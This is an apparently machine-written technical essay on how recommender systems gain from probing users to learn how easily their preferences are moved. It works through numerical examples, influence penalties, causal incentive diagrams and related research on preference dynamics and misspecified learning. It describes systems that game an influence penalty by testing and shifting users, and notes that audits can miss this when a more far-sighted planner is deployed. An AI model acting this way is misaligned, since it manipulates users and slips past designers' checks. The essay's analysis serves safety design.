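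The incentive to test favours strong tests over gentle ones. A perfectly clear test with twice the expected loss would net 3, compared with 2 for the test that is right 90% of the time, so the system would choose the clearer test. Because informative content tends to be influential, that test may shift users' preferences more.

A system can still gain from gentle probes if it can repeat them. Suppose each reading is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. After a first reading of "steady", another tailored session has an expected value of zero, so the system loses nothing on average by taking a second reading. The probability that both readings are "steady" is 0.31, and in that case the chance that the user is easily moved falls to 10%. Each of the nine remaining sessions is then worth 0.6, which makes the overall expected gain about 1.7, more than the initial loss of 1. So even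 if a designer makes each reading too weak to justify a single probe, the system may still gain from a series of them.

### One test for many users

A test is worth more if its result applies to other people. Suppose N subscribers share one susceptibility, as they do in a model with a single value for everyone. The system probes one of them and uses the answer for all of their later sessions, ten each. The knowledge is worth 5N, while the expected cost of the probe is still only λ/2 − 1. The probe pays whenever

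λ < 2 + 10N

With one user, a λ of 12 or more prevents the system from testing that user. With 1,000 users, λ must be at least 10,002 to prevent testing. For any fixed λ the designer picks, the system gains by testing one user once there are enough users.

The result depends on the example's assumption that steady users have a susceptibility of exactly zero. If it were 0.01 instead, tailoring would be worth 1 − 0.01λ even for a steady user, and a λ of 100 would make it worthless for everyone. The probe would then have no purpose, but the designer would have prevented it only by giving up tailored sessions altogether. At λ = 99, where tailoring a steady user's session has a benefit of just 0.01, probing one subscriber is still worthwhile once the answer applies to 980 of them.

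Whether subscribers share the same susceptibility also affects how many of them the system tests. If each subscriber's susceptibility is independent of the others', the system tests all 1,000 and shifts about 500. If they all have the same susceptibility, it tests only one person. Far fewer people are affected, but the penalty does much less to protect that person. Partial pooling falls between these two cases, because each test gives the system some information about everyone but leaves some uncertainty about each person.

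### Three reasons to shift a user

A recommender may shift people's preferences for reasons other than learning, and a designer needs to tell the reasons apart because removing them takes different design changes. Causal influence diagrams help with part of this. They have nodes for the system's decisions, its utility and everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision shows information available to the system when it makes that decision.

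*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives tests that a designer can apply to the diagram alone. A variable can have value of information if it provides information, beyond what the system already observes, about a utility that the decision affects. It can have value of control if the system would benefit from setting it, whether or not the system can set it. The system can have an instrumental control incentive over the variable if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. For example, the subscriber's susceptibility has value of information. It also has value of control, because the system would gain if she were steady. But as long as no session can alter her susceptibility, the system has no instrumental control incentive over it.

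An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes two incentives a system can have to change a variable. In its example, software recommends how many calories a person should eat, using a step count from a fitness tracker. More physical activity would improve the person's fitness directly, so the software has an incentive for direct control of activity. It also has an incentive for information, because better tracker firmware would make the step count more accurate, which would help the person's fitness only by improving the software's recommendation.

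The same distinction applies to the subscriber. A probe affects the score by this path:

first session → her reaction → choice of later sessions → score

If the system shifts her taste because the new taste is more profitable, the path is different:

first session → her preferences → score

The second path, from the session through her preferences to the clicks, covers two motives that the diagram can't separate. One is to shift users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. For example, a service with a lot of horror and few good comedies gains if its subscribers come to like horror. The other is to make users more predictable. Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that a recommender might raise its click rate with posts that provoke strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

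Asking what would happen if the system knew more does separate them.

| Reason for shifting users | If the system knew their susceptibility | If it could also foresee every choice |
|---|---|---|
| To learn how they respond | Disappears | Disappears |
| To make them predictable | Remains | Disappears |
| To make them easy to satisfy | Remains | Remains |

The first motive also gives the system no reason to push users towards any particular taste. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an input of −2 reduces the variance as much as an input of 2. In Klenske and Hennig's example, the expected cost has two low points, one on either side of zero, so the system can learn by pushing in either direction. A recommender with a similar choice could push some users one way and others the opposite way, which a penalty on the average signed shift would miss. The other two motives lead the system to move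 people towards particular tastes, which an auditor is more likely to notice.

Removing a system's incentive to change a user's opinions may not remove its incentive to test her. Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that designers reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. But if the objective also includes an influence penalty that depends on her susceptibility, the system would still have a reason to test her, because it could learn from her reaction which later sessions will incur a small penalty.

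The tests on these diagrams show which incentives a structure allows but not how strong they are, so a penalty with λ = 0.5, where knowledge is worthless, has the same diagram as one with λ = 4. The 2019 and 2021 tests also cover only a single decision, while a probe needs at least two. A designer can still apply them by fixing the rule for later decisions in advance and treating those decisions as ordinary nodes. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete graphical test for value of information with several decisions, but it leaves control incentives to future work.

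### Whether the penalty already covers the probe

Someone might object that none of this is a fault, because the penalty applies to the probe as to any other session and is already included in the loss of 1. If λ correctly measures how bad it is to shift a person's preferences, then the system has calculated that the test's benefit outweighs its harm. A designer who dislikes the result should raise λ.

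The arithmetic is right, and for a single user the argument has some force. She might accept an even chance of one unwanted influence in return for an even chance of ten sessions that suit her. Across many users, however, different people receive the harm and the benefit. Out of 1,000 subscribers with independent susceptibilities, about 500 are steady and gain 11 each, counting the probe itself. The other 500 have a net loss of 3 each and get only plain sessions afterwards. The total is 4,000, the same as under a policy that gives everybody 4, so the two policies are equal when judged by the sum over users. The choice of λ was not meant to settle whether it is acceptable to influence some people in order to serve others better.

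A better version of the objection is that the example applies the penalty only once, although a changed preference may last. The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues sums the shift over every step, so a lasting change would be penalized at each one. If the easily moved subscriber's shift lasted through all eleven visits, the expected loss from the probe would be 0.5 × 44 − 1 = 21, far more than the 5 it could gain. Penalizing the shift for as long as it lasts would therefore protect a user whose reaction gives the system information only about her. This protection would fail once five people shared the same susceptibility, because the gain from the knowledge would then be 25, which exceeds the loss of 21.

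The designer also has to know that λ is too low before raising it, and an ordinary audit may not show this. With λ = 4, a system that plans with frozen beliefs gives no tailored sessions, so auditors would find no shifts and might conclude that the penalty works. If the company later installs a system that plans further ahead, with the same objective and λ, the new system will test every new subscriber on her first visit.

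## What it takes to learn how preferences change

To keep the arithmetic short, the running example assumes that one tailored session is enough to show whether the subscriber is easily moved. Learning how a real person's preferences change is harder, because a service has to separate her susceptibility from the tastes she started with, from changes that would have happened anyway, and from noise in her choices. More records don't always help, because their usefulness depends a lot on what the service was showing her while it collected them.

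### Why a steady policy reveals too little

Let h be how much the subscriber likes horror, measured from a neutral point, and let u be how much horror the service shows her in a week. Suppose her liking follows the rule

h_next = a h + b u

where a is the share of her liking that would last until next week without any suggestions, and b is her susceptibility. The service personalises in the usual way and shows horror in proportion to her liking, so u = 0.5h every week. Substituting this into the rule gives

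h_next = (a + 0.5b) h

The service can only learn the sum a + 0.5b from its records, however many years they cover. Suppose her liking falls by 5% a week, so the sum is 0.95. It could be that a is 0.95 and b is 0, and the suggestions have no effect. Or it could be that a is 0.75 and b is 0.4, and her liking would fade quickly without the suggestions. Both explanations fit the records, but they predict very different results under any other policy.

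| Her liking after ten weeks, as a share of today's | If suggestions do nothing | If suggestions sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| Present policy (u = 0.5h) | 60% | 60% |
| No horror at all (u = 0) | 60% | 6% |
| Twice as much horror (u = h) | 60% | 405% |

An influence penalty measured against having no recommender would be zero under the first explanation and large under the second. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the kind available would determine it. Here the sum is identified, but a and b separately are not. Random ups and downs in her liking don't help separate them, because the service responds to each one by the same rule.

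The service can separate a from b if it sometimes departs from its rule. Control engineers call such variation excitation, and they call it persistent if it keeps testing every combination of the unknowns as the record grows. If the service adds a random amount v to its usual amount of horror each week, the standard error of its estimate of b is about

σ / √(sum of v²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the weekly noise in her liking. With σ at 0.2, a standard error of 0.1 requires the squared departures to add up to 4. That could mean 16 weeks with departures of 0.5, or 400 weeks with departures of 0.1. Each departure also pushes her liking by bv, and the squares of those pushes add up to 4b² either way.

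Records from many people can supply the variation instead, if the service treated similar people differently for reasons unrelated to their tastes. The service can learn the average response from such records but, as with pooling, remains uncertain about any one person.

### Recommendations that measure and move at once

The example above assumed that the service could see how much she likes horror. In practice it has to recommend something and watch her reaction, and the recommendation may change what it measures. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a model with exactly this feature. As in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method, the value of an item q to a person with preferences p is the product p·q. Here she reports that value as a rating, which lies between −1 and 1 because both lists are scaled to length one. The same product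 determines how the item changes her:

p_next ∝ p + η (p·q) q

Here η sets the size of the change, and rescaling keeps p at length one. If she likes an item, her preferences move towards it, and if she dislikes it, they move away. (Under the mere-exposure rule they would move towards it in both cases.)

Suppose the service shows her the same item over and over. If r₀ is her first rating and r_t her rating after t showings, the rule implies

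1/r_t² − 1 = (1/r₀² − 1) / (1 + η)^(2t)

With η at 0.5, a rating that starts at 0.20 rises to 0.29, 0.42 and 0.57, and reaches 0.84 after five showings. So a recommender designed to get high ratings has very little to learn. It only needs to find one item that the user likes slightly and keep showing it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from a perfect rating then stays below a fixed limit, however long the service runs.

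They also give a test for a service that doesn't know which items she likes. The service takes two items that point in roughly opposite directions, picks one at random and shows it for σ² log(T)/a² rounds, where σ measures the noise in her ratings, T is the total number of rounds and a depends partly on how strong her initial leanings are. If the ratings add up to a positive number, the service keeps the item. Otherwise, it switches to the other.

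Suppose T is 1,000, σ is 1 and a is 0.5, so that the test lasts 28 rounds, and η is 0.1. If her rating of the test item begins at 0.5, it ends at 0.99, and if it begins at −0.5, it ends at −0.99. The service very probably learns whether her rating started above or below zero, but by then it has pushed the rating almost all the way in that direction.

Dean and Morgenstern object to this kind of outcome and turn to recommendations that hold preferences steady. To make these, the service needs to know her initial preferences in full. They prove that it can recover them from her ratings if the items it shows cover every dimension of taste. A service that shows only horror may fail. Suppose the dimensions are horror, comedy and documentaries. A subscriber with initial preferences (0.6, 0.8, 0) loves comedy, and one with (0.6, 0, 0.8) loves documentaries, but if the service shows them the same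 horror films and nothing else, their ratings will always match.

The proof assumes ratings without noise, and its guarantee is local, meaning that the ratings distinguish a person's true initial preferences from similar ones, but a very different set might still fit the same ratings. The proof also takes as given the rule by which preferences change, including η. The method therefore learns a person's initial preferences, and Dean and Morgenstern leave open how to estimate an unknown rule from data. Their results are mathematical and use no data from people.

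### How much variation an unknown rule needs

Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, take up the case in which the rule itself is unknown. Their model is

x_next = A x + B u + noise

y = u · C x + noise

where x stands for the person's hidden preferences, u for the item and y for her reaction. A describes how her preferences carry over from one step to the next, B how items move them, and C how they show in her reactions. The system knows none of the three.

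Nobody observes x, so the method uses the records to estimate how an item shown several steps ago changes her reaction to the item shown today. If each item is a list of p numbers, there are p² such effects for each step of delay, or p²L unknowns over L steps.

The number of unknowns grows quickly. In one of the paper's simulations, p was 3 and L was 50, which makes 450 unknowns. The error peaked at about 500 observations, when the record first contained as many usable equations as unknowns, and then fell. A film service that described its films with 20 numbers and followed their effects over ten steps would have 4,000 unknowns for each person. At one recommendation a night, it would need about eleven years to collect as many equations as unknowns, even without allowing for noise. The proven guarantee requires roughly L times as much data, and whether that factor is necessary is an open problem.

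The guarantee also depends on how the items vary. Sattar and colleagues draw each item at random, independently of the past and with equal variation in every direction. They prove that a long enough record then tests every combination of the unknowns, and that the error shrinks with the square root of the record's length, so halving it takes four times as many observations. For a film service, this would mean choosing films without regard to her taste, which can lead people to use the service less, as Kalra's field experiment showed.

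A second result in the paper doesn't require random items. It applies to any recorded sequence that tests all the unknowns at least a little, and it bounds the error separately for each combination of them. The resulting limit on prediction error is loose when a new sequence of items is unlike the recorded ones. A designer could use this limit to identify which policies the records provide information about, and to distrust a penalty computed for the others.

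The model is of limited use for an influence penalty because it assumes that the effects of past items fade. The method treats the effect of anything older than L steps as a small error, so it assumes that no change of taste is permanent. Permanent changes are one of the main things the penalty is meant to prevent.

The method can also recover preferences only up to a change of coordinates. Doubling every number in x, doubling B and halving C leaves every predicted reaction the same, so the records can't show whether a user's preferences moved by one unit or by two. A penalty on the distance between two sets of preferences would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A penalty on how differently the user would react to the same item avoids this problem, because the doubling and halving cancel. The shift D that Carroll and colleagues measured in 2022 is a difference in reactions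 of this kind.

Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) include changing preferences among their examples of such systems in the tutorial *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*. They point out that engineers usually simplify control by designing the part that estimates the state separately from the part that acts on it, but that this separation fails when the action also affects the measurement (the dual effect).

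### Steering a person's history to chosen points

Showing people random items is an untargeted way to learn how their preferences change. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022), the recommender chooses the histories at which it measures a person's preferences. Her history is the share of each item among all her past choices. At every visit the recommender offers a menu of k items out of n, and she picks one with probability proportional to its score. The scores depend on her history through an unknown function, called her preference dynamics, which the method learns.

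The recommender starts by offering the items the user has chosen least, until her history is an even mix. It then offers menus that move her history to a chosen point close to the even mix. There it shows her a series of overlapping menus, keeping each one long enough to count her picks and work out the relative scores. It steers her back to the even mix and repeats the procedure for the next point. Once it has visited every point, it fits the function, stops experimenting and uses the result to choose all later menus.

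The user's history must stay nearly the same while the recommender counts her picks, so each count must be much shorter than the history before it. This makes accurate measurement slow. For a maximum error of ε, the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε² for counting and 1/ε³ for each move that steers her history, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the measurements ten times as accurate therefore takes 100 times as many rounds of counting and 1,000 times as many rounds of steering.

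The method relies on local learnability. A class of functions is locally learnable if measurements from a small region of histories are enough to predict the scores everywhere. Agarwal and Brown prove that polynomials of limited degree are locally learnable, as are certain combinations of waves, which could describe someone who goes through phases. Functions made of separate pieces, including a common type of neural network, are not locally learnable.

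Even when the condition holds, measurement errors grow a lot when the recommender extrapolates beyond the region it measured. Suppose there are 100 films, so that an even mix gives each a share of 1%, and that a film's score depends only on its own share. If the dependence is linear and the recommender measures it at shares of 0% and 2%, an error of 0.001 in each measurement can become an error of about 0.1 at a share of 100%. If the dependence is quadratic and the recommender measures it at 0%, 1% and 2%, the same errors can become an error of 19.6 at a share of 100%, although scores can only lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore requires far more precise measurements for polynomials of higher degree. An influence penalty has to be calculated for histories such as a month of nothing but horror, which are far from where the recommender took its measurements.

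The steering also assumes that the viewer never loses too much interest in any item. To guarantee that the recommender can reach the chosen points, Agarwal and Brown require every item to keep a score of at least k²/n, whatever her history. With 100 films (n) and menus of five (k), even the least attractive film must always have at least a quarter of the highest possible score.

The distant histories are hard for the recommender to reach because a user's history includes everything she has ever chosen, and the recommender can only add to it. Suppose she has watched 100 films, half of them horror. To bring horror down to a quarter, she has to watch 100 other films. To bring it back to a half, she has to watch 100 horror films. Going down to a quarter again takes 300 films, and going back up takes another 300, which brings her total to 900.

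Agarwal and Brown derive a lower bound on how many choices this takes, which applies even to a recommender that can force every choice and read the user's scores without using up any choices. If, for any two histories it has to visit, each gives some item a share at least d larger than the other does, the total number of choices grows by a factor of at least 1 + d with every move from one history to the next. Visiting 40 histories, each dominated by a different genre so that d is one half, would take more than seven million choices.

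In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2024), the same two researchers give older choices less weight. Suppose each choice loses 1% of its weight whenever she makes another, which gives her an effective memory of about 100 choices. It then takes about 69 non-horror films to reduce horror from half to a quarter of her remembered history, no matter how many films she has watched in her life. When memory is long but fades, the researchers no longer need to assume local learnability, only that her scores change smoothly with her history.

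In exchange, the recommender learns only how she behaves near her present history, not the whole function, and has to measure again as that history changes. A service using this approach would have to keep testing her for as long as she subscribed, and it couldn't predict much about the effects of a policy that would take her far from that history. The method also assumes the recommender knows how quickly old choices lose their influence, although that rate is itself part of how her preferences change. Both papers rely on proofs about idealised users.

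### Repeating an item to measure boredom

A change in preferences can also be temporary. People tire of a song after hearing it several times and enjoy it again after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this with a level of satiation s for each item:

s_next = g (s + 1) if she has just had the item, and g s if she has not

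enjoyment = base − c s

The retention factor g is the share of satiation that lasts until the next step, and c is how strongly satiation reduces her enjoyment. Random noise also affects s. Together, g and c make up the rule of change that the system has to learn.

Their algorithm has three stages, which they call explore, estimate and plan. It first gives her each item many times in a row. The first serving shows her base enjoyment, since she has no satiation yet, and each later serving shows how far her enjoyment has dropped. For example, if the base is 10, g is 0.5 and c is 3, her enjoyment without noise is 10, 8.5, 7.75 and 7.375, so the drops are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Successive drops lie on a straight line:

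next drop = g × drop + g c

The slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.5, so dividing the intercept by the slope gives c = 3. When the measurements are noisy, the algorithm fits the line by least squares, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. It then uses the estimates to plan several steps ahead, sometimes holding back a favourite item until her enjoyment has recovered.

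The exploration stage takes about T^(2/3) of T rounds, so over 1,000 evenings the service would use about 100 for repeats. The repeats have to be evenly spaced, because the equation linking one drop to the next changes with the length of the gap. For this reason Liu and colleagues keep learning separate from ordinary service. They note that the system can't reset a person to her initial state, as it could restart a game. They therefore compare the algorithm with the best plan that starts from the state its past choices have left her in.

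The experiments tested the method only on simulated users, with five items and between 60 and 400 rounds. The estimates improved at the predicted rate, and the loss from having to learn grew roughly as T^(2/3), also as predicted.

A subscriber would probably object less to this test than to one that changes her tastes, because in the model all the boredom wears off. But the model can't represent any other effect, because her base enjoyment is fixed and repetition can only lower how much she enjoys an item. The formula for c takes an absolute value, so if repeated horror films made her like horror more, the algorithm would record this as boredom of the same strength.

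In one case, the system does not need to learn the rule. Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same base, g and c, and there is no noise, the best plan is to offer them in rotation, whatever those values are. A system that accounted for this would have no reason to run the test.

### Probing a driver to learn a fixed trait

Some robotics papers openly describe their experiments on people as probing. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), an autonomous car drives in front of a human driver and tries to find out how fast the driver would like to go. Both the car and the human are simulated. The simulated human is based on a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, with a desired speed of 25 metres per second.

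Both cars start at 20 metres per second, 100 metres apart. The autonomous car starts by assigning equal probability to 30 possible values of the driver's desired speed. It alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing, and updates the probabilities according to how well each value explains the driver's reactions. After 50 seconds, the most probable desired speed is 23.56 metres per second. A version that only watches estimates 19.86.

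The watching car has the same problem as the film service with a steady policy. While it travels ahead at 20 metres per second, a driver who wants to go at 20 behaves much like one who wants to go at 25. Their reactions differ clearly only when the car changes how it drives.

While it probes, the car chooses the manoeuvres that it expects to change its beliefs the most, as measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. (Earlier planners also included a term for gathering information, but Wang and colleagues measure that information differently.) This objective rewards learning in itself, whereas the value of information in the previous section was zero whenever the result could not change a later choice. A recommender with a similar objective would have an incentive to test people even when the answers were of no use to it, and even without an influence penalty.

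Wang and colleagues assume that people keep their driving style, so testing a driver doesn't change the desired speed of 25, and repeated probes give more accurate estimates of it. But a subscriber's taste in films could change while the service was probing it. The service would then have to estimate both the changing taste and how its own tests change it, as in the model of Sattar and colleagues.

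The car then uses what it has learned to influence the driver. Wang and colleagues set a cutoff of 23 metres per second. If the car estimates that the driver wants to go faster than that, it approaches a gap in the traffic in the inner lane and slows down to block the driver, who then changes lanes. The estimate from watching, 19.86, is below the cutoff, so a car that only watched would have left this driver alone.

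## When the system's beliefs about users are wrong

Most of the methods so far assume that one of the models the system considers describes the user correctly. Statisticians call it misspecification when none of them does. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior in that case, and the posterior can put very high probability on a wrong model.

The two models of the subscriber from earlier give her a 20% chance (if steady) or a 60% chance (if easily moved) of picking the horror film from a mixed list. Suppose both are wrong and the true figure is 35%. The service starts with equal probabilities for the two models and shows her 100 mixed lists, and she picks horror from 35 of them. The probability of the steady model rises to 99.9%, although it predicted only about 20 horror picks, because the other model's prediction of about 60 fits even worse and the posterior only compares the two. If she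 had picked horror 42 times, the probability that she was easily moved would have risen to 99.7%.

The usual measure of how far a model is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the true probability of each outcome and Q(x) is the model's. At a true rate of 35%, the steady model's divergence is 0.061 and the easily-moved model's is 0.127. The difference looks small, but it accumulates with every pick, and after 100 picks it favours the steady model by more than 700 to one.

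*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. If there is more than one such model, the posterior may never settle among them. If the subscriber's true rate were about 38.7%, the two models would be equally far from the truth, and the system could swing between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other for as long as it watched her. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much richer families of models. Adding more models therefore solves the problem only if some of them come close to how people really change.

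*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares models of how neurons connect. To test what happens when the true model is missing, the neuroscientists generated data from one model and then removed it from the list of candidates. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models rather than spreading evenly over them. Almost all the models that ended with zero probability were among the furthest from the true one. So a posterior over wrong models can still rule out the worst of them, even when the high probability it gives the top model is unjustified.

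### Where models of users are likely to go wrong

Some effects appear late. A series might not change what a subscriber wants to watch until months later, when a new season starts or a friend brings up the subject. The records in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation covered ten steps per user, so they could not include effects that took longer to appear.

The system may also be wrong about how preferences lead to choices. Suppose the subscriber clicks whatever is at the top of the list, and the top item is always horror. A choice model that ignores position will attribute her clicks to a taste for horror. If the service then moves horror down the list and she stops clicking on it, the model will record a change of taste that never happened.

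A model may ignore differences between users. A system that believes 1,000 subscribers have the same susceptibility to influence tests only one of them. If half of them are easily influenced but the one it tests is not, it will give tailored sessions to the other 999 and shift the preferences of about 500 of them at once. Testing only one person seemed advantageous only because the system wrongly believed that the subscribers were alike.

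The prior may also rule out the people who most need protection. A value with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the data. Suppose the designer allows susceptibilities (γ in the mere-exposure rule) of up to 0.05, and one user's is 0.3. As data come in, the system's posterior for her susceptibility will concentrate near 0.05, the closest value allowed. The system will then predict that five similar horror films move her 23% of the way towards them, when they move her 83%.

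### A shift that shows too late

In the running example, a tailored session is worth 1 if the subscriber is steady and −3 if she is easily moved. After the first tailored session, the system waits a few days and tailors ten more if her choices haven't changed. Suppose the system is right that half of subscribers are easily moved, but the shift in their preferences doesn't show in their choices until after the eleventh session.

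The probe then clears everyone. The system forecasts a gain of 10 for each user over the ten tailored sessions. The true average is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10

The probe itself lowers the total by another 1 on average. A system that planned with frozen beliefs would have given everyone plain sessions, for a total of 0. The ability to plan for learning therefore lowered this system's total by 11 per user, although the system had calculated a gain of 11 per user.

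If the system treats it as a fixed fact that half of all subscribers are easily moved, it can notice that something is wrong, because the chance of 20 steady readings in a row is then about one in a million. But a system with partial pooling also learns how common easily moved people are. If it starts by treating every possible share as equally likely and then sees 1,000 steady readings, it will put the chance that the next subscriber is easily moved at 1 in 1,002. It will explain the missing reactions by concluding that people are steadier than it had thought, and it will stop testing, since tailoring now looks safe for everyone.

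### What the fitted network got wrong in 2022

Carroll and colleagues could measure this kind of error because they knew the true dynamics of their simulated users. The table compares four recommenders' true scores with the fitted network's estimates. The score is the same sum of three values as before.

| Recommender | True score | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
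| Penalty, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the network | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the network | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The network overrated the two recommenders without a penalty, which shifted users most, and slightly underrated the other two. It still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, as Carroll and colleagues stress. But for the recommenders trained on the true users, it estimated the penalty's advantage at 5.96, when the true advantage was 9.72. A company that required an improvement of at least 8 to adopt the penalty would have rejected it because of this error.

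The largest error, 3.81, is for the unpenalised recommender that learned by trial and error on the network itself. One possible reason is that such training finds policies that score well partly because the network is wrong about them. This is only a suggestion, since it rests on one example in one simulated environment.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values of β, which measures how strictly users' choices follow their preferences. In the simulation, β depends on the preferences themselves. The network still predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true dynamics, although it did worse with larger errors in β. Its predictions of held-out choices also got worse as the choice model became more wrong. Checking those predictions can therefore help a designer, who can observe choices but not preferences,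 detect a wrong choice model.

The test is mild because the wrong model kept the right form and only β was off. A subscriber who clicks whatever is at the top would not fit that form. If the service never varied the order, a model that ignored position could predict her held-out clicks perfectly and still be wrong about her taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that several distributions over preferences may lead to exactly the same choices. They did not find this troublesome in their experiments, which they attribute to the mathematical form they had chosen for those distributions.

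The part of the method that reconstructs how a user's preferences would have changed under random recommendations did somewhat worse than the other parts. This may be because it has to start from estimated initial preferences and predict the effects of a recommender other than the one that produced the records. One of the penalty's two baselines depends on this reconstruction.

### When the system's own choices decide which model fits

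Berk's result concerns a learner that watches data it doesn't influence. A recommender influences its own data, so which wrong model fits best can depend on what it does. Economists have studied this under the name of Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced. In such an equilibrium, each person acts in the best way given her beliefs, and her beliefs are the best fit to the data that her own actions produce. For a system that moves through states, *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the best-fitting model as the one that minimises

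Σ m(s, a) × D(s, a)

where m(s, a) is the share of time the system spends in state s taking action a, and D(s, a) is the model's divergence from the truth there. A model can be badly wrong about an action the system never takes without any loss of fit.

Suppose that up to two horror films a week don't change the subscriber's taste, and every further film that week moves it by 0.5. The service considers only straight-line models, in which every film moves her taste by the same amount b. If it starts cautiously, with one film a week, b = 0 fits the data perfectly, so the service concludes that it can safely show her seven. Seven films would in fact shift her taste by 2.5 that week, or about 0.36 per film.

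*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to Markov decision processes and distinguishes steady states with "exhaustive learning", in which the agent believes it has nothing more to learn. In other steady states, an action may look best only because the agent is not updating its beliefs. The system that gives plain sessions forever under frozen-posterior planning is in a steady state without exhaustive learning.

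Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, show that planning ahead can make matters worse. In their example, a seller believes that one of two demand curves is correct, but both are wrong. She chooses among three prices, rescaled to −1, 0 and 1. The table gives her profit at each price.

| Price | If curve A were true | If curve B were true | In fact |
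|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

When she is fairly sure of curve A, she charges 1. Her profit of −1.3 is then closer to curve B's prediction, so her belief moves towards B. When she is fairly sure of B, she charges −1, and the result moves her belief back towards A. She would learn nothing from charging the middle price, because both curves predict the same profit there.

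A seller who cares only about present profit charges the middle price whenever her probability for A is between one quarter and three quarters. Her belief eventually drifts into that range, and she stops experimenting. A sufficiently patient seller never charges the middle price. She expects to gain a great deal from finding out which curve is right, so she experiments forever, and her beliefs never settle. Each experiment earns her −1.3 when the middle price would have earned −0.3. (Fudenberg and colleagues calculate exactly how patient she has to be, which depends on how noisy her profits are.)

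She can still end up worse off, because section three's argument that information can't lower expected utility uses the system's own probabilities, which may be wrong. The patient seller calculates the value of information correctly but uses two demand curves that are both false.

The agent may not notice that she is going round in circles. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that every sequence of profits has some probability under her model, so a Bayesian need not reject it. They add that the result may describe what happens before someone runs a separate test and drops the model. They also prove that beliefs settle, however patient the agent is, if the same model is closer to the truth for every action. The delayed effect meets this condition because no session causes a visible reaction in time, so the steady model always fits best and the system's beliefs settle on the wrong answer.

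### Active learning bias

A system that probes its users relies on its model of them first to choose which data to collect and then to learn from those data. When the model is wrong in both roles, the resulting error is called active learning bias.

A small calculation shows how the bias can arise. Let x be the share of horror in a month's suggestions, from 0 to 1, and suppose the true shift in the subscriber's taste is x². The service assumes the relation is a straight line, which would make the two ends of the range the most informative to test, so it tries months with no horror and months with only horror. The line through those results is shift = x. If the service had instead chosen shares at random over the whole range, the fitted line would have been shift = x − 1/6. Averaged over the range, the squared error is 1/30 for the first line and 1/180 for the second, so choosing the months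 that seemed most informative made the error six times as large.

Testing only small amounts fails in the opposite direction. If the service keeps x between 0 and 0.2 to protect her, it will fit a line that predicts a shift of 0.19 for a month of nothing but horror, when the true shift is 1.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) used simulations to study this in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Their learner picked each observation to maximise the information it expected to gain about the model's parameters. In one set of 1,000 simulated experiments, the true relation was a quadratic curve. When the learner assumed a quadratic or cubic curve, either of which can represent the truth, it learned faster by choosing its own data than by sampling randomly, though both methods ended up equally accurate. When it assumed a straight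 line, it predicted worse than a learner with random data.

For models of this kind, the best sequence of observations doesn't depend on the results, so the learner would have picked the same points however poorly the model fit. The further the true curve was from the best straight line, the larger the bias.

They also simulated an experiment on preferences, in which simulated people chose whether to accept gambles from a set of 200 or keep what they had. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, weighing each outcome by its probability. The simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Again, the learner that chose its own questions predicted people's choices worse than one that asked about gambles at random. When the people followed expected utility theory, choosing the questions made learning faster and didn't harm the predictions.

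Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the error into parts. Let t be the true value, m the prediction of the best model in the family, and l the prediction of the model that the system actually learns. Then

(l − t)² = (m − t)² + (l − m)² + 2(m − t)(l − m)

averaged over the cases that matter. The first term comes from having the wrong family and no data can reduce it. The second comes from having learned imperfectly. The third depends on whether the two errors point the same way. If the true shift is 5 and the best model predicts 4, a learned prediction of 3 gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a learned prediction of 5 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

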